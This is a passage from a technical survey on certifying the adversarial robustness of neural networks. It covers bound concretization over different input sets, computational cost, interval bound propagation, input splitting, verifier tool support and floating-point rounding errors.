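| CIFAR-10, deep | 10.8% | 10.9% | 13.4% | 69.8% |

The simplex lines verified up to 14.4 percentage points more images than the usual lines in the same time. On three of the four networks, the box-based hull achieved at least four fifths of that gain without using the simplex, by relaxing the weighted sum and the ReLU together. Fitting the relaxation to the simplex added another 1.6 to 2.5 points and was about 100 times as fast as the box-based hull. The box-based solver stopped after a fixed number of steps, so it might have come closer to the simplex result with more time.

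A large gap remains between verified accuracy and accuracy under attack, and the solver accounts for little of it. On the base CIFAR-10 network, a commercial solver that solved the simplex relaxation to optimality verified 48.6% of images, and the fast method verified 48.0%. The rest of the gap must come from looseness in the relaxation and in the ranges computed for hidden neurons, or from attacks that the test did not find.

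Singh and colleagues also applied the method to a classifier that identifies a dish from a photograph and its recipe. The attacker could replace the recipe with any text built from a vocabulary of 1,000 words. The network averages the word embeddings, so the text affects the output only through each word's share of it, and these shares form a point in a simplex. The set is very large, but each of its corners is a text that repeats one word. For two networks trained against such attacks, the usual lines verified 17.9% and 8.0% of the test cases, and the simplex lines verified 42.2% and 32.8%. A third network with a different training balance had the highest accuracy on clean data, at 92.3%, but only 19.2% under attack, and neither method verified more than 1.3% of the cases.

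The two robust networks had clean accuracies of 86.3% and 87.3%, slightly below the 87.8% of a network that used only the photograph, so they may have become robust mainly by learning to ignore the recipe.

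## What each set costs to compute

A verifier may concretize tens of thousands of linear bounds for one image, so the total computation depends on both the number of bounds and the work per bound. The table lists the work for one lower bound, where N is the number of input coordinates and a pass means a few arithmetic operations on each coordinate.

| Input set | Work per linear bound |
|---|---|
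| Box, or ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 ball | One pass |
| At most t changed pixels | One pass, then picking out the t lowest contributions |
| Patch at any position | One pass, then about four additions or subtractions per pixel |
| Word substitutions | One embedding-length product per replacement, then the dynamic program |
| ℓ1 ball clipped to a box, or box with one linear constraint | One pass, then a sort (about N log N steps) |
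| ℓ2 ball clipped to a box | One pass per step of the search for μ |
| Linear change with k parameters | k passes |
| Ellipsoid with a full covariance matrix | N passes |
| General polytope | One linear program |

For word substitutions, scanning the lists of replacements takes much longer than the dynamic program. With 20 words, eight replacements each and embeddings of 300 numbers, the scan needs 48,000 multiplications. If the attacker may replace up to six words, the dynamic program's table has about 140 entries. Computing the bound over a ball around the same embeddings takes 6,000 multiplications. For a clipped ℓ2 ball, 30 steps of bisection narrow the range for μ by a factor of a billion. This is more than enough, because every positive μ gives a valid bound.

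### Compared with forming the coefficients

Suppose a network has n inputs and m layers of n neurons each. Concretizing one bound with a closed form takes about n operations, so concretizing the bounds for every neuron takes about mn². The operation count for the whole CROWN procedure grows as m²n³, which is larger by a factor of mn, the number of neurons.

For a network with 3,072 inputs and five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons, forming the coefficients of every hidden neuron's lower bound takes about 103 billion multiplications. The dual norms take 31 million operations and the products a·x₀ take another 31 million, so concretization accounts for about 1/1,600 of the operations. Its share of the running time is probably larger, since fetching numbers from memory can take longer than the arithmetic. Even the 30 passes for a clipped ℓ2 ball would add only a few percent to the operation count.

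Zhang and colleagues timed CROWN in all three norms on fully connected networks. The table gives average seconds per image on one CPU core.

| Network | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 1.25 | 1.26 | 1.37 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 3.54 | 3.79 | 3.57 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 22.43 | 21.82 | 16.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 | 71.62 | 71.51 | 49.28 |

The norm made little difference to running time on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the ℓ∞ runs were about a quarter to a third faster. Computing the dual norm takes too little time to explain a gap of 22 seconds. The binary search for the certified radius is a likelier cause, since it may take a different number of rounds when the radii differ by a factor of several hundred. Fast-Lip also ends with a dual norm, but it was slowest for ℓ∞ on both the four-layer MNIST network and the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network.

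Among the sets with closed forms, only a full ellipsoid requires much extra computation. Multiplying a coefficient vector by a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix takes 9.4 million operations, so doing this for all 10,240 hidden neurons would take 97 billion, almost as many as forming the coefficients. The verifier can avoid most of this work by multiplying the first layer's weights by the matrix once, which takes about 19 billion operations. Each backward pass then gives bounds directly in terms of the parameters z.

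With few parameters, the same trick reduces the total computation. For a brightness shift, the merged first layer has a single input, so the last multiplication of each backward pass takes almost no computation. This halves the total in the five-layer example.

The forward mode that Xu and colleagues describe also suits input sets with few parameters. It stores linear bounds on every neuron in terms of the input and updates them layer by layer. Each bound needs one coefficient per input coordinate, so 3,072 for a 32×32 colour image but only one for a brightness shift. For the brightness shift, a forward pass takes little more computation than IBP, and every neuron's bounds can be concretized without a separate backward pass. However, forward bounds are usually looser than backward ones, because the method fixes them before it reaches the later layers that combine the neurons.

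Selecting the worst pixels also adds little time on a GPU. For attacks that change up to t pixels, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen made GPUPoly, a verifier that originally handled only boxes, add up the t worst contributions. Each GPU thread adds up the terms for some of the coordinates, and the threads combine their sums in pairs. In the new version, each thread also keeps its t lowest contributions, so combining two results takes about t steps instead of one. In tests with up to 200 changeable pixels and t up to 6, the new version took about as long as the original and was sometimes faster. The tighter bounds also sped up an exact verifier that splits the problem into subsets of pixels, by an average factor of 3.16 on that verifier's hardest benchmarks.

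### When the last step becomes expensive

With a general polytope, concretization can take most of the computing time. If each linear program takes 10 milliseconds, 20,000 of them take 200 seconds, nearly three times as long as CROWN's slowest average in the table. A search for the certified radius would solve them again at every trial value. It is faster to use a box around the polytope for the hidden neurons and call the solver only for the nine margins. The hidden-layer bounds will be looser, but the solver then needs less than a tenth of a second. Solving two programs per direction was practical for Everett and colleagues because they used the solver only for the faces of the next polytope.

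Some methods use a solver to choose the best combination of relaxations as well as the worst input. One of these, which Zhang and colleagues call LP-Full, solves a linear program for each neuron that includes all the relaxed layers below it. On small networks, LP-Full was orders of magnitude slower than CROWN.

The closed forms also depend on the bound being linear. Zhang and colleagues tried quadratic bounds on the activation functions, which can follow a curve more closely. Minimising a quadratic function over a ball can be a non-convex problem, so they chose bounds that kept it convex and solved it with projected gradient descent, which moves downhill and returns to the ball whenever it leaves. It usually converged within a few iterations. But if it stops early, its current value is not a safe lower bound, for the same reason as with a clipped ℓ2 ball. Unlike a linear function, a quadratic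 function can also have a lower minimum over the convex hull of a set than over the set itself. For example, the minimum of x² is 1 over the two points −1 and 1, but 0 over the interval between them.

Concretization also takes a larger share of the time when a verifier reuses stored coefficients. In Clip-and-Verify, reusing them cut the time per subproblem from as much as 10 seconds to 0.3 seconds. Replacing a one-pass formula with a 30-pass search could cancel most of that speedup.

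### Interval bound propagation

IBP uses the shape of the input set only in the first layer, where the formula for that set gives each neuron's exact range. Every later layer has a box as its input set, whatever the original set was, so it uses the box formula. Computing each neuron's range takes one pass over its inputs, so the whole method takes about mn² operations. This is comparable to running the network twice, or to CROWN's concretization step alone.

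The first layer should use the set's own formula. If a program first encloses the input set in a box, it replaces an ℓ1 ball with the much larger ℓ∞ ball of the same radius. For example, if the running example g is a first-layer neuron and ε = 0.1, the ℓ1 formula gives a range of 0.4 to 1.0, while the box gives 0.05 to 1.35.

Even with exact first-layer ranges, IBP loses the limit on the total change to the input. Suppose each first-layer neuron of a convolutional network sees a 3×3 window of a 32×32 image, which fits 100 non-overlapping windows. For an ℓ2 ball of radius ε, each neuron's range must allow a change of size ε in its window, and the box of ranges allows all of these changes at once. Together, changes of size ε in all 100 windows have an ℓ2 norm of 10ε. In the ℓ1 case, the total is 100ε. An ℓ∞ ball does allow a change of ε in every window at once, so treating the windows separately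 causes no loss. This is one reason IBP suits ℓ∞ better than the other two norms.

Later layers add error whichever norm is used. In auto_LiRPA's introductory example, which verifies an adversarially trained image classifier against ℓ∞ changes, IBP usually gives a very loose bound, CROWN gives a reasonably tight one almost instantly, and α-CROWN gives the tightest of the three within a few seconds.

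If IBP supplies only the hidden ranges, the backward pass from the output takes the most computation. The amount grows with the number of classes, since 1,000 classes give 999 margins per image. During training, Xu and colleagues reduce this with loss fusion, which bounds the training loss directly instead of bounding every margin first. According to the library's documentation, the speedup is about 50 times for datasets with 200 or 1,000 classes.

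### Splitting the input set

Cutting a box in half gives two smaller boxes, so the verifier can use the same formula on each, but half a ball is not a ball, so the ball formula does not directly apply. In the running example, the bound over the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.1 is 0.3225. Suppose the verifier cuts this ball at x₁ = 0.5. In the half where the first pixel does not get darker, the worst change leaves that pixel unchanged. The other three coefficients have norm 2.291, so the exact minimum is 0.7 − 0.229 = 0.471. In the other half, the minimum is still 0.3225.

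Enclosing each half in a simpler set wastes most or all of the gain:

- The smallest ball around half a ball is the original ball, because the flat face has the same radius. The bound stays at 0.3225 on both sides.
- A box gives 0.35 on the first half and 0.05 on the second. The second number is much worse than the bound for the uncut ball.

The constrained formula still gives the exact answer. The cut is a single linear constraint, and its multiplier β = 3 cancels the first coefficient and gives 0.471. Further cuts along the coordinate axes need no more multipliers, because the remaining region is always the ball intersected with a box. For a given μ, the best change to coordinate i is the value closest to −aᵢ/μ that the cuts allow, so one search over μ is enough, however many cuts there are. Cuts based on hidden neurons usually run diagonally through the input space, and each adds its own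 multiplier.

Discrete sets are easier to split. Dividing a word's list gives two shorter lists, and dividing a set of patch positions gives two smaller sets. With a limit of δ replacements, the verifier can also separate the sentences that keep a certain word from those that replace it. The first group allows up to δ replacements among the other words, and the second allows up to δ − 1.

Splitting one coordinate at a time helps little when there are thousands of coordinates, whatever the set. If a linear bound has 3,072 coefficients of equal size, preventing one coordinate from moving in the direction that lowers the bound reduces how far the bound can fall over an ℓ2 ball by 0.016%. Input splitting is therefore mainly useful for networks with few inputs and for sets with few parameters.

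### What the tools accept

auto_LiRPA's *API Usage* describes a general class for input sets and names three examples: ℓp balls with p at least 1, a limited number of changed entries, and synonym substitutions. Each class has a function called `concretize`, which takes the clean input, the coefficients and a sign that selects the lower or upper bound. Supporting a new set mainly means writing this function, along with one that prepares the initial bounds.

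Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen point out that Xu and colleagues' version of the class for changed entries assumes values between 0 and 1 and one channel per pixel. Changing one colour pixel can alter three values, so a limit that counts single values must be 3t to cover t colour pixels. This is looser than necessary, because it also lets the attacker change one value in each of 3t different pixels.

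For an unsupported set, users can run auto_LiRPA unchanged on a supported set that contains it, request the linear coefficients as well as the final numbers, and concretize the bound over the smaller set themselves. In the running example, the bound computed for the ℓ∞ ball gives 0.05 over the ball but 0.55 over the brightness shifts inside it. The library also accepts hidden-layer ranges from another method and can keep whichever are tighter, those ranges or its own.

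ModelVerification.jl's *Input-Output Specification* lists the input sets that this Julia toolbox accepts for its versions of CROWN, α-CROWN and β-CROWN: boxes, zonotopes, polytopes, convex hulls and star sets (linear images of polytopes). A tool that accepts a set may not compute the exact minimum over it, because it may first enclose the set in a box.

The competition's problems use VNN-LIB, a text format whose original version describes inputs and outputs with linear inequalities. This format can express boxes and polytopes, and it can express the possible positions of a patch as a list of alternatives, one for each position. It can't express an ℓ2 ball, because no finite number of linear inequalities describes a round surface, so users have to give the verifier the norm and radius in some other way.

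### Rounding errors

The formulas so far assume exact arithmetic, but computers round almost every result. Suppose a program keeps four significant digits and computes a lower bound by starting from −100, subtracting 0.04 five times and adding 100.1. The exact answer is −0.1. But −100.04 rounds to −100.0, so the subtractions have no effect and the program returns +0.1, which would lead it to accept a false proof. Adding the five small numbers together before subtracting them gives the right answer.

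Single-precision numbers, which most networks use, have about seven significant digits. Adding N of them one after another can cause an error of up to about N × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values. For 3,072 terms whose absolute values sum to 100, the worst-case error is about 0.018. The actual error is usually far smaller because rounding errors partly cancel. Adding in pairs, as GPUPoly does, lowers the worst case to about 0.00007, and double precision lowers it to about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ even without pairing.

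Errors are more likely to matter in a search for the certified radius, because the search increases ε until the lower bound is barely positive. Reporting a slightly smaller radius leaves some room for error. In the running example, reducing an ℓ∞ radius by 0.0001 raises the bound by 0.00065.

This is only a safety margin, and a rigorous proof needs a limit on the total error. One method rounds every operation on a lower bound down and every operation on an upper bound up. Another calculates normally and subtracts the largest possible error at the end, which for the final sum takes one extra pass to add up the absolute values. Either method also has to cover the earlier steps, because a and b already contain rounding errors, and a rounded slope can make a ReLU's upper line dip slightly below the function. Using double precision only for the last sum would not remove those errors.

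A separate program can also check the verifier's output. LeanDojo's *CROWNNodeCertAlphaBeta* describes part of such a checker, written in the proof assistant Lean, for certificates in the style of α,β-CROWN. The checker reads the bounds from a file and compares the rounded numbers within a stated tolerance. The tolerance prevents harmless rounding differences from causing a rejection, but a bound closer to zero than the tolerance can pass the check and still have the wrong sign.

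A proof about the network as an exact mathematical function may not hold for the program that runs it, because that program also rounds, and different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order. For the proof to cover the program, the lower bound on the margin has to exceed the largest rounding error the program can make on any input in the set.
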